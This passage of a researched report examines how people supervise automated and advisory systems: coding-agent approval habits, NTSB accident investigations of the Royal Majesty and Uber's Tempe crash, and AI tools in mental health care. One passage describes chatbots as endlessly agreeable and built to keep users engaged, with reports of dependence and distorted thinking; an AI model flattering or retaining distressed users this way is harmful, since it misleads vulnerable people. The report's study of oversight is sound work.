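These results are consistent with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions. The Swedish radiologists may well have overlooked many of the cancers that the AI left unmarked, as the British readers did when prompts were missing, but the trial was not designed to measure that. If they did, they missed a larger share of the tool's errors while the total number of undetected errors stayed level or fell. This is the expected arithmetic result when a tool makes few errors of its own.

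The trial's researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer, nor did they measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm), which is a concern because the trial found more cancers. The researchers also did not test how well the radiologists read without AI afterwards, so they could have missed a loss of skill like the one suspected in Poland.

### Coding agents and the end of step-by-step approval

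Programmers increasingly give whole tasks to AI agents that edit files, run commands and test the results. Many of these agents wait for the user's permission before each significant action, which makes them similar to advisory tools. If the user turns off the permission requests, the agent becomes a form of partial automation, and the user has to notice problems and interrupt it.

Anthropic published usage figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with hundreds of sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that complacency alone does not explain why they let it act without asking.

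Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This change could be sensible, since someone who has to approve fifty harmless commands in an hour will probably stop reading them. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced. Usage logs record only the problems someone noticed, so researchers cannot use them to count the errors that users missed.

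In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do the work. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect in the agent's code, one that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. They had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result and missed the other 61%. In 79% of these failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

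Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This counts somewhat against the view that users become better supervisors as they work with agents, at least for errors that produce no visible symptom. Programming skill helped people catch these errors, and heavy use of agents might erode it. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand said their own coding skills were getting rusty.

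Learning about missed errors may have helped participants catch later ones. The researchers showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of the increase. Seeing a failure also seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success can restore trust.

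The participants' typing and mouse movements were a poor indicator of how well they supervised. On tasks where they fixed the silent defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, and they took nearly twice as long overall. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair, but they probably spent much of it reading. A log of approvals and interruptions does not record this reading. An experienced user who approves no individual steps but reads the finished code may therefore be supervising more closely than a new user who clicks "yes" at every step.

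## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can often establish, for a single case, what a supervisor was looking at when a machine failed and what warnings were visible. Usage logs and crash statistics rarely show either. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does much of this work. It is an independent agency that determines probable causes and makes recommendations but does not assign blame.

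### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the problem began the day before, when an antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after departure.

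Without the antenna, the ship's GPS receiver could not get a position from the satellites. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, and here it did not correct for wind or current. The receiver marked its data as invalid but still labelled them as coming from a GPS unit. The autopilot's designers had expected a GPS unit to send only satellite positions, so they had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. The autopilot steered by the estimates while the ship drifted off its route by about half a mile an hour.

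The receiver did give a warning, chirping for one second and then showing "DR" and "SOL" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. But it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch could do most of his work. The installer could have connected it to a loud external alarm but did not.

The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the cable had failed, this alarm was comparing two estimates based on the same speed and heading data, so it stayed silent. The officers had learned to depend on it because it had usually gone off during earlier, brief GPS faults, when the map on the radar screen had also jumped about. A silent alarm and a steady map therefore looked like evidence that the positions were good. The depth alarm did not warn the crew either, because someone had left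 it at zero, the setting for harbours. At the usual three metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the faulty receiver, so plotting twice as often would not have revealed the error. A separate receiver that used radio stations on land showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Two of the officers said they had compared the receivers from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked them. The definition of complacency requires a standard, which in this case is the traditional practice of using at least two independent sources. The officers fell short of that standard by relying on one source rather than by checking too seldom.

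Automation bias played a part in the final hours. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes and assumed it was that buoy, though glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes could not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

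The NTSB found that the probable causes were the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on warning signs. The manufacturer's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

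### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car carried one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

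The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid stopping hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. By the end of that second, it could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard just to lessen an impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

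A camera inside the car showed that, while the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds. Just before the crash, she looked down for five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

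This accident offers unusually good evidence of complacency because investigators could measure how much the operator looked away and compare that with how much attention the situation required. The footage doesn't show why she looked away, however. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but she might also have watched the show while driving an ordinary car. The NTSB also wrote that people are more likely to become complacent the better a system is, a stronger claim than the mixed laboratory results support.

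Uber had made the operator's inattention more likely and more dangerous. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and had the driver do both jobs. This let Uber run more cars, but it removed a colleague who might have noticed the pedestrian or the operator's phone use. Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage, although reviews over the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking the company's ban on phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's footage before the crash.

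Nobody outside the company had to approve these arrangements. Arizona had no safety review for test programmes, and the federal government only invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment. Sixteen had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated how those systems would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. Without any reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre got broadly similar results with a dummy on a closed course.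 In this situation, the more automated car was probably more dangerous than the standard Volvo. That supports the strongest version of the transition claim for one set of circumstances, but the cause was the disabled safety systems as well as the driver not watching the road.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

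### BlueCruise and Autopilot

Owners of cars with supervised driving systems have the same monitoring task as the operator in Tempe, but they are not trained or employed to do it. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles on motorways eight days apart. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

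In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane. A witness changed lanes to avoid it, then saw another vehicle hit it in her mirror. The Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia, a driver had just swerved around two stopped cars, but lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford hit the stopped cars, and both of their drivers died. Collision Repair Mag reports that in both crashes, investigators found no braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

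The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, but it gave the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash as the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment. A drunk driver might have hit the same cars without BlueCruise, so this crash is weak evidence of how the system affects a sober driver's attention. The crash does show that the system kept operating for a driver unfit to supervise it.

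KVIA reports that Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerned the system's design. The agency asked Ford to improve driver attention and reduce excessive speeding, and asked the government for performance standards and better driver monitoring. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla driver had relied too much on Autopilot, the NTSB had already asked six carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

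The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can order recalls, unlike the NTSB. In April 2024 it closed a long investigation of Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It found that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. NHTSA concluded that Tesla let drivers use the system very freely but had weak checks on their attention. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which may lead drivers to expect more than the system can do. Other carmakers tended to use words such as "assist".

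Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger controls and warnings. As soon as NHTSA closed its earlier inquiry, it opened a new one into whether the recall had worked, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse some of the changes. NHTSA then opened two investigations of Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving system, one in October 2024 into crashes in poor visibility and another in October 2025 into cars that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights. NHTSA has also opened an investigation of BlueCruise, according to WardsAuto.

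### Checks that fail together

In these cases the machines mostly worked as designed. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, Uber's software held off braking, and investigators found no fault in BlueCruise. The designers had relied on a person to handle the remaining danger, but nobody had made sure that the person would notice it.

Managers could have thought the ship was better protected than it was. The Royal Majesty had an hourly plot, a position alarm and a map display, and its captain visited the bridge several times a day. Four independent checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 10,000. But when every check uses the same receiver, a single fault in it defeats them all. The NTSB thought an autopilot able to compare the GPS position with that from the land-based navigation system might have prevented the accident.

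The NTSB treated Uber's removal of the second operator as the loss of a layer of protection, and Uber went back to two operators after the crash. A second person probably helps, but on the Royal Majesty, two lookouts reported seeing the red lights, and it made no difference because the officer who received their reports trusted the map more. A second observer is useful only if someone acts on their reports or if they can intervene directly.

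Feedback also matters more than the total number of warnings. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the tablet alerted the operator that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She received no such alert when the software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian. An alert at the first change would have given her several seconds' warning, although alerts at every uncertain classification might have been so frequent that she ignored them.

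### What case reports leave out

Accident investigators study failures that somebody missed. Failures that people caught are rarely recorded, and nobody can calculate a miss rate without counting them. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. None of the company's 37 earlier crashes and incidents involved hitting a pedestrian. The accident record would be the same whether attentive operators had prevented many collisions or the software had handled the pedestrians while operators looked at their phones.

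Investigators also have difficulty judging how unusual a person's conduct was. The Tempe operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same road earlier that evening, and without the crash probably nobody would have watched the footage. Other operators may have done the same every night. To find out, an investigator would have to review a random sample of trips that ended safely.

Knowing the outcome makes warnings look clearer than they were. Red lights off the port side seem decisive to a reader who knows that the ship was 17 miles off course. When the second officer saw them, the map showed the ship on its track, and the crew had found the system reliable for years. That evening, a fishing vessel radioed a cruise ship about its position, apparently to point out that large cruise ships did not usually go there. The Coast Guard thought the call conveyed no urgency and would not have alerted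 anyone to danger. Some of the criticism is still fair, because rules the officers already knew called for rechecking the ship's position when they could not find a buoy, and the second officer made up a sighting instead.

Adding up many cases does not solve these problems. NHTSA's 956 crashes show that drivers misuse Autopilot in recurring ways, but measuring the risk also requires the distance driven. If drivers have 20 crashes in 10 million miles with one system and 100 in 100 million miles with another, the second system has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate. The counts are also incomplete. No federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash, and KVIA reports that, according to the NTSB, manufacturers therefore often cannot report such crashes properly. Investigation files are good evidence of how supervision fails, but they cannot show which stage of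 automation fails most often or does the most harm.

### Who answers for a missed failure

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

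The prosecution after the Tempe crash fits her description well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No individual faced charges for removing the second operator, switching off the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, or leaving the camera footage unwatched.

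The NTSB's findings fit her argument less well. In both the Royal Majesty and Tempe investigations, the agency named the company and the system's design alongside the person on watch. In a tribute to Bainbridge, Strauch traces this approach to the work of Charles Perrow and Jens Rasmussen after Three Mile Island, who attributed such accidents to the systems around operators rather than to "bad" operators. But an NTSB report has a different purpose from a trial, and federal law bars its use as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

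There is also a serious case for holding the operator responsible. She had completed at least three weeks of training, including practice with jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Arizona law requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbids them to watch video while driving. Company policy banned phones. An operator who obeyed any of these rules would probably have looked up in time. Both the company and other road users can reasonably expect a person supervising a dangerous machine not to watch television.

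This argument is much weaker for someone who never had a fair chance to catch the error. When the Royal Majesty's antenna cable failed, the officer on duty could easily have missed a one-second chirp in another room, whereas the lookouts told the second officer about the lights during his watch the following evening. A supervisor's blame therefore depends on what the design allowed them to notice and whether they chose to ignore it. The Tempe case did not settle how a court would weigh a company's design against an operator's choice, because the operator pleaded guilty and no jury had to decide.

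The operator and the company could each have prevented the death, so blaming the operator does not excuse the company. Punishment also does little to keep the next operator watching the road. Uber had already fired nine people for using a phone at the wheel, but an operator whose footage nobody watched had little reason to expect to be caught. After the crash, the company installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, which protects pedestrians even when the operator is not looking.

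## How advisory AI is used in mental health services

Mental health professionals who use AI at work use it mostly for paperwork and looking things up, so the error a busy therapist is most likely to let through is probably a wrong sentence in a client's record. Few mental health professionals supervise anything like Uber's self-driving test car. Developers also offer tools that score risk, suggest treatments or draft replies, and chatbots that talk to clients while staff watch. How likely staff are to notice a mistake depends on what they have to check and what they can check it against.

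### What the person has to check

| Tool | What the person has to decide | What they can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Session notes | Does the draft match what happened in the session? | Their memory, or a recording if the service keeps one |
| Risk scores | Is this client in more or less danger than the score suggests? | The conversation, the client's history, a direct question |
| Treatment suggestions | Does this plan suit this client? | Treatment guidelines and their own judgement |
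| Drafted replies | Is the message accurate, safe and right for this client? | The conversation so far |
| Chatbots watched by staff | Does someone need to step in? | The messages, as they appear or afterwards |

Session notes should be the easiest of these to check, because whether the client said something is a matter of fact. A therapist who reads the draft the same afternoon has a good chance of spotting an invented detail. An omission is harder to catch because the therapist has to remember the missing remark with nothing on the page as a prompt. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that reviews of AI scribes, which turn recorded conversations into notes, found omissions, remarks attributed to the wrong person and subtle inventions. None of the systems evaluated was consistently free of errors.

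Van Zyl also predicts that psychologists who edit notes instead of writing them will reflect less on their sessions and remember them less well. If this is right, the tool would gradually weaken the memory that therapists need to check its drafts.

A risk score reduces a conversation to a number, so checking it means reading the conversation or talking to the client. Counsellors have an obvious reason to check a high score, since they are about to act on it, but a low score gives them no action to prepare for, so they can easily move on without checking.

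When AI helps counsellors write replies, it matters whether the counsellor or the software writes the first draft. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a peer counsellor who has typed "You'll be fine" to a client. The software suggests acknowledging the client's feelings and offers the counsellor a chance to rewrite the message before sending it. This counsellor can compare the suggestion with their own answer, whereas one who starts from the software's draft has to notice what is wrong with it without having thought the reply through.

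A chatbot watched by staff is partial automation, because its messages stand unless someone intervenes. *Mind Companion* (2026) is a prototype animated character designed to talk with patients under clinical supervision. Professional psychotherapists rated the verbal content of its replies as equal to or better than that of human therapists' replies, but they judged each reply in isolation. A clinician supervising a real conversation also has to notice if the chatbot neglects a danger that the patient mentioned twenty minutes earlier, even if each reply is good by itself.

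### How many professionals use AI

*Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,077 people, conducted in early 2026 with the help of the Swedish Psychological Association. Of the 990 who answered the question about using generative AI at work, 30.5% did so daily or weekly, and more than a third had never done so. The most common use was finding information and checking facts, so some psychologists check facts with a chatbot and then have to decide whether to trust its answers. Respondents rated their competence with generative AI lower than their general digital competence.

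Psychiatrists seem to use AI at least as widely, though mainly for paperwork. More than 2,000 practising psychiatrists in the United States and Canada answered a survey at about the same time. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) reports that 20% used AI for note-taking, 12% used it for administrative tasks and 40% had not used it in their practice. The association corrected these numbers in June 2026 but did not change the accompanying text, which still describes most psychiatrists as not using AI, contrary to the corrected 40%.

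Other doctors may use AI more than psychiatrists do. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of respondents, who came from many specialties, used AI professionally. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. Part of the gap may come from differences in the survey questions, since a psychiatrist who looks up a drug interaction with a chatbot might not count that as using AI in practice.

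These figures don't show how carefully psychiatrists check AI output, because they count a psychiatrist who signs a draft note unread the same as one who compares each note with the recording. Among the psychiatrists, 80% were moderately or very concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI, and only 18% felt very well informed about it.

### Plans for moving from assistance to autonomy

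Stade and colleagues proposed introducing AI into psychotherapy in stages modelled on those for self-driving cars. Their running example is cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, a structured treatment in which patients keep a sleep diary and follow a fixed schedule.

| Stage | Comparison with cars | What the software does for a patient with insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Emergency braking, lane departure warning | Collects the past week's sleep diary before the session |
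| Collaborative | Adaptive cruise control, lane keeping | Summarises the diary, explains the treatment and proposes a sleep schedule, all of which the therapist reviews and adapts |
| Fully autonomous | A car that needs no human oversight | Delivers the whole course of treatment without a therapist's initial review |

Stade and colleagues leave open whether full automation is a proper goal, and they doubt that an autonomous system could yet handle a patient with several disorders and a history of suicide attempts. Some US states now restrict full automation by law. For the short and medium term, Stade and colleagues think assistive or collaborative tools are more appropriate. Their cautious advice could still leave services for years at the collaborative stage, where software produces much of the content and a person has to catch its mistakes. Norman was most worried about the equivalent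 stage in driving automation.

One risk they list for the collaborative stage is that busy therapists may fail to check or adapt the software's content, especially if the time it saves leads to higher caseloads. They raise this as a possibility to plan for and do not report having observed it.

Caseloads could grow too large for careful review. Suppose a therapist spends five hours a week writing to 20 clients, or 15 minutes on each. With AI drafts, a careful review takes six minutes, so the same five hours would cover 50 clients. But if some therapists start skimming, their manager might assume that reviews need only that long and give everyone 75 clients, which leaves four minutes per draft. Even a conscientious therapist could not review them all properly, and it would be wrong to blame the resulting errors on complacency.

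Stade and colleagues also mention the opposite problem, that drafts needing heavy correction may save little time. A therapist might then stop using the tool, or keep it and lower the standard for what needs correcting.

The collaborative stage includes two arrangements. In one, a therapist reviews each message before it is sent. In the other, a chatbot conducts a structured treatment while a clinician monitors the conversation and takes over when necessary. If the clinician is called away for an hour, unapproved drafts stay in the queue under the first arrangement, but under the second the chatbot continues the conversation unmonitored. Requiring approval therefore gives some protection when the clinician is absent, but none if the therapist approves every draft.

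Imel, Creed and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy*, avoid a single path towards autonomy by sorting tools according to what they automate. Their categories, as the University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* describes them, are:

- **A:** scripted chatbots, which choose among replies that people have written in advance
- **B:** software that evaluates therapists' sessions and gives them feedback
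- **C:** software that suggests questions, phrasing or interventions to a therapist, who delivers the care
- **D:** software that generates its own replies and treats patients directly, with or without supervision

With a scripted chatbot, clinicians can approve every sentence before any patient sees it, and the remaining danger is that the software picks the wrong one. In category B, the software checks the therapist. This is more like emergency braking than lane keeping, and PARTS found the largest safety gains from emergency braking. The comparison is limited because a car can detect an obstacle far more objectively than software can judge a therapist's empathy, so someone still has to notice when the feedback is wrong.

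Vivek Srikumar, one of the framework's creators, asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest kind of tool when simpler ones, such as note-taking software, could already help. His colleague Imel has a commercial interest in the lower-risk uses, having co-founded Lyssn, which develops AI to improve the quality of behavioural health services. The argument is still reasonable, but it depends on buyers knowing what they have bought. According to the university, patients and even health systems often can't tell which kind of technology they are using. A clinic that mistakes a generative chatbot for a scripted one will not assign anyone to read its messages.

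*Mind Companion* is hard to place on a single scale. It draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which Stade and colleagues gave as an example of the less standardised treatment that software would deliver only at the autonomous stage. Its developers have attempted such treatment while keeping the clinician involved.

*AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems by how long they can stay coherent and how much of a case they can handle. A level 1 system answers questions, as in a written exam. A level 2 system can hold a sensible conversation for one session, and a level 3 system can do so over several weeks under continuous human oversight. A level 4 system could manage most of a treatment lasting months and would call a clinician for crises, ethical problems and unusual cases. A level 5 system, which could treat almost anyone, is hypothetical.

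Level 4 comes closest to what Norman wanted, a machine that alerts its supervisor when it has a problem. It also depends entirely on the system detecting its own uncertainty. If the system misreads a patient's hint at suicide, it will not alert anyone, and a clinician who has come to expect an alert in every crisis will assume nothing is wrong. The officers of the Royal Majesty made the same assumption when their position alarm did not sound. A service could reduce the risk by having clinicians read some of the conversations the system did not flag, which would also show how often it fails to alert them when it should.

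### How far therapy resembles driving

Schuster and colleagues think the comparison with self-driving cars fits poorly. A car has to process huge amounts of sensor data and react within milliseconds. Conversation is slower and carries far less data, but words and intentions are ambiguous, and success is much harder to measure. Schuster and colleagues use these differences to predict how the technology will develop. The differences also affect the person who supervises it.

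Supervisors of advisory tools usually have more time than drivers of partly automated cars, who have seconds to react. A therapist can take an hour to think about a drafted message or ask a colleague. The sudden takeover, which causes much of the danger in partly automated driving, rarely arises. Crisis lines are an exception. Srikumar points out that a counsellor there may have only five or six exchanges in which to connect with a stranger and reduce the danger, so a bad suggestion may do harm before anyone reconsiders it. In other services the extra time is an advantage, provided that caseloads are small enough for staff to use it.

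Feedback is worse in therapy. A counsellor may never learn that a risk score was too low. A therapist who accepts a treatment suggestion and then sees the client do badly still learns little about whether the suggestion was bad because, as Stade and colleagues note, many patients don't respond to good treatment.

Suicide is the outcome that services most want to prevent, but it is so rare that it provides poor feedback on a risk tool. Suppose, for illustration, that one client in 2,000 dies by suicide in a given year. A counsellor who sees 100 clients a year would expect one such death in 20 years, too few to learn whether the tool's low scores are safe to rely on. A large service with 20,000 clients would expect about ten a year. If a faulty tool raised this to 12, nobody could distinguish the increase from ordinary variation between years. Services therefore have to judge risk tools by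 something more frequent, such as whether a second clinician who reads the same conversation agrees with the score. But clinicians also find suicide hard to predict, so their agreement is an imperfect standard.

There may be no agreed standard for judging treatment suggestions. Stade and colleagues expect therapists to produce very different plans for a patient with post-traumatic stress, substance use, chronic pain and serious difficulties in relationships. A therapist who accepts a plan they would not have written may be deferring too much or may have learned something. The miss rate has no clear meaning unless people agree on what counts as an error. Stade and colleagues suggest grading mistakes by seriousness, so that missing a mention of suicidal thoughts is unacceptable but getting the name of a patient's partner wrong is tolerable. A service could then at least count the errors that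 matter most and that nearly everyone would recognise.

The patient's role also differs from a passenger's. Schuster and colleagues stress that patients are never passive passengers, since therapy works only if they take part. This gives therapy a check that driving lacks, because a patient who reads a session summary knows whether they said what it attributes to them. But patients can correct only what they see. A passenger can tell that the driver is looking at a phone, while a patient who receives a warm, fluent message in their therapist's name can't tell whether the therapist read it before it was sent, and may trust it more because they assume the therapist did.

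The idea of stages also fits therapy chatbots less well than self-driving cars. A developer can't send a car out alone until it drives reasonably well, because it would crash, but a chatbot can talk to patients alone even if it is bad at therapy. Schuster and colleagues observe that some systems already combine high autonomy with limited clinical effectiveness. A staged plan gives software more independence only after it has been shown to work, but nothing about the technology enforces that order.

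They also describe guided internet therapy, where light supervision seems to work. Patients follow a programme and get human help when they ask for it. Results are comparable to those of in-person therapy, and a recent meta-analysis they cite found no clinically relevant difference between help on demand and regular guidance. This counts against any general rule that less human involvement means worse care. But the finding transfers poorly to generative tools. Most guided programmes are fairly static, so clinicians could check the content once, in advance, whereas a language model produces new content for every patient.

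### Errors in everyday use

In 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of AI transcription in social care. Social workers reported errors that included mentions of suicidal thoughts their clients had never expressed. Social care records are similar to mental health records in content and use. A false entry like this could lead the next worker to treat the client as a suicide risk, and the client may have trouble getting it removed. Stade and colleagues had placed the drafting of session notes in their assistive stage, among tasks they considered low in risk. But other professionals act on these records, so an error can be serious even if the drafting is simple.

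These reports document errors by the software, but they are weaker evidence about complacency, because a social worker who reports a false mention of suicide has noticed it. They do not show how many similar errors went into the records unnoticed, or how long people spent looking for them. A service could estimate how many errors staff miss by comparing the drafts and signed versions of a random sample of notes with the recordings. If the drafts of 200 notes contained 50 errors and the signed versions still contained 30, the miss rate would be 60%. Before calling staff complacent, the service would need to check whether they had enough time to catch more errors.

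Van Zyl's commentary warns that psychologists will accept AI recommendations uncritically and lose diagnostic skill, but much of its evidence also comes from other fields, including the trial in which physicians received flawed advice from a language model and the Polish colonoscopy study. Van Zyl acknowledges borrowing from medicine where evidence from psychology is missing. The inference is plausible, since therapists are unlikely to be immune to an effect seen in radiologists and recruiters, but the size of the effect in therapy is unknown. Experiments on mental health clinicians' decisions are a better guide, though they take place outside ordinary work.

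The most useful figures on staff oversight of chatbots come from a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave about half of them access to it. Staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

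The 13 corrections show that the chatbot made mistakes and that supervisors caught some of them, though participants could already have read the messages by then. Calculating a miss rate would require someone to recheck the messages that the supervisors let pass. The conditions also favoured careful supervision, because research staff knew that the safety of a new treatment depended on them and had to stay attentive only for the length of a trial. Even so, they must have read a great many harmless messages for each one that needed action, and people do this kind of monitoring badly in laboratory experiments. A clinic that ran the same chatbot for years, with staff who had other duties, could expect them to miss more.

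There is even less evidence from crisis lines. Some of the Utah researchers are working with SafeUT, the state's text-based crisis line, on tools that evaluate counsellors' sessions and give them feedback. The university describes this as development work and gives no results. This approach avoids some of the danger because the software comments on a conversation only after it has ended. A supervisor might still start reading the ratings instead of the conversations, and would then miss whatever the software overlooked. Srikumar expects crisis lines to depend heavily on AI eventually because too many people need help for staff to manage without it. If he is right, counsellors will have to judge AI suggestions under more time pressure than almost anyone else in mental health care.

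### People who consult a chatbot alone

Many people ask a general chatbot for help without any professional involved, so the distressed user is the only person checking its advice. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for mental health support, including almost half of the users in severe distress. These users are poorly placed to catch errors, since someone convinced that they are worthless may be persuaded by a reply that agrees. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* includes conflicting views on whether chatbots belong in therapy at all, but its background text describes chatbots built on language models as endlessly agreeable and often designed to keep people using them. In a Czech survey of 1,760 adults from spring 2026, described in Lupa.cz's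 *Třetina dospělých už řešila s AI svou psychickou krizi*, 13.4% of users had delayed seeking professional help or gone without it because of AI, and 8.4% had changed their prescribed medication in connection with using it. The survey doesn't show how many of them came to harm, or what they would have done otherwise. Among US psychologists whose patients had continuing conversations with chatbots, 68% had patients who felt supported or understood, but 36% of psychologists reported patients becoming dependent on a chatbot and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions, according to AGI's *Intelligenza artificiale, la psicologia e i pazienti* (2026). In a British poll of 197 practitioners, reported in Newton's *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (2026), 88% were worried about the lack of clinical oversight. An overworked therapist who skims a draft is still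 more likely than a user in crisis to recognise dangerous advice, so even weak supervision can be better than what many people have now.

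## Experiments with advisory tools in mental health care

The staff who supervised Therabot recorded the errors they caught, but nobody counted the ones they missed. Researchers can count both when they know the right answer to every case. Two teams have done this with psychiatric and developmental diagnoses and treatments. Others have tested tools in working clinics or with volunteers, where they could measure how people responded to advice but not how much bad advice people failed to catch.

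### Choosing an antidepressant

Doctors often find the right antidepressant by trial and error, and about a third of patients have not recovered after trying as many as four. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested whether a tool's advice would improve the choice. They recruited 220 US clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists. The clinicians read cases about patients who had each tried one common antidepressant without success and had a medical reason to avoid certain others.

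Each clinician saw 17 cases, which were variations on five basic patients. Five cases came without advice, and 12 came with a recommendation that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a machine-learning model. Eight recommendations were good and four were bad, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

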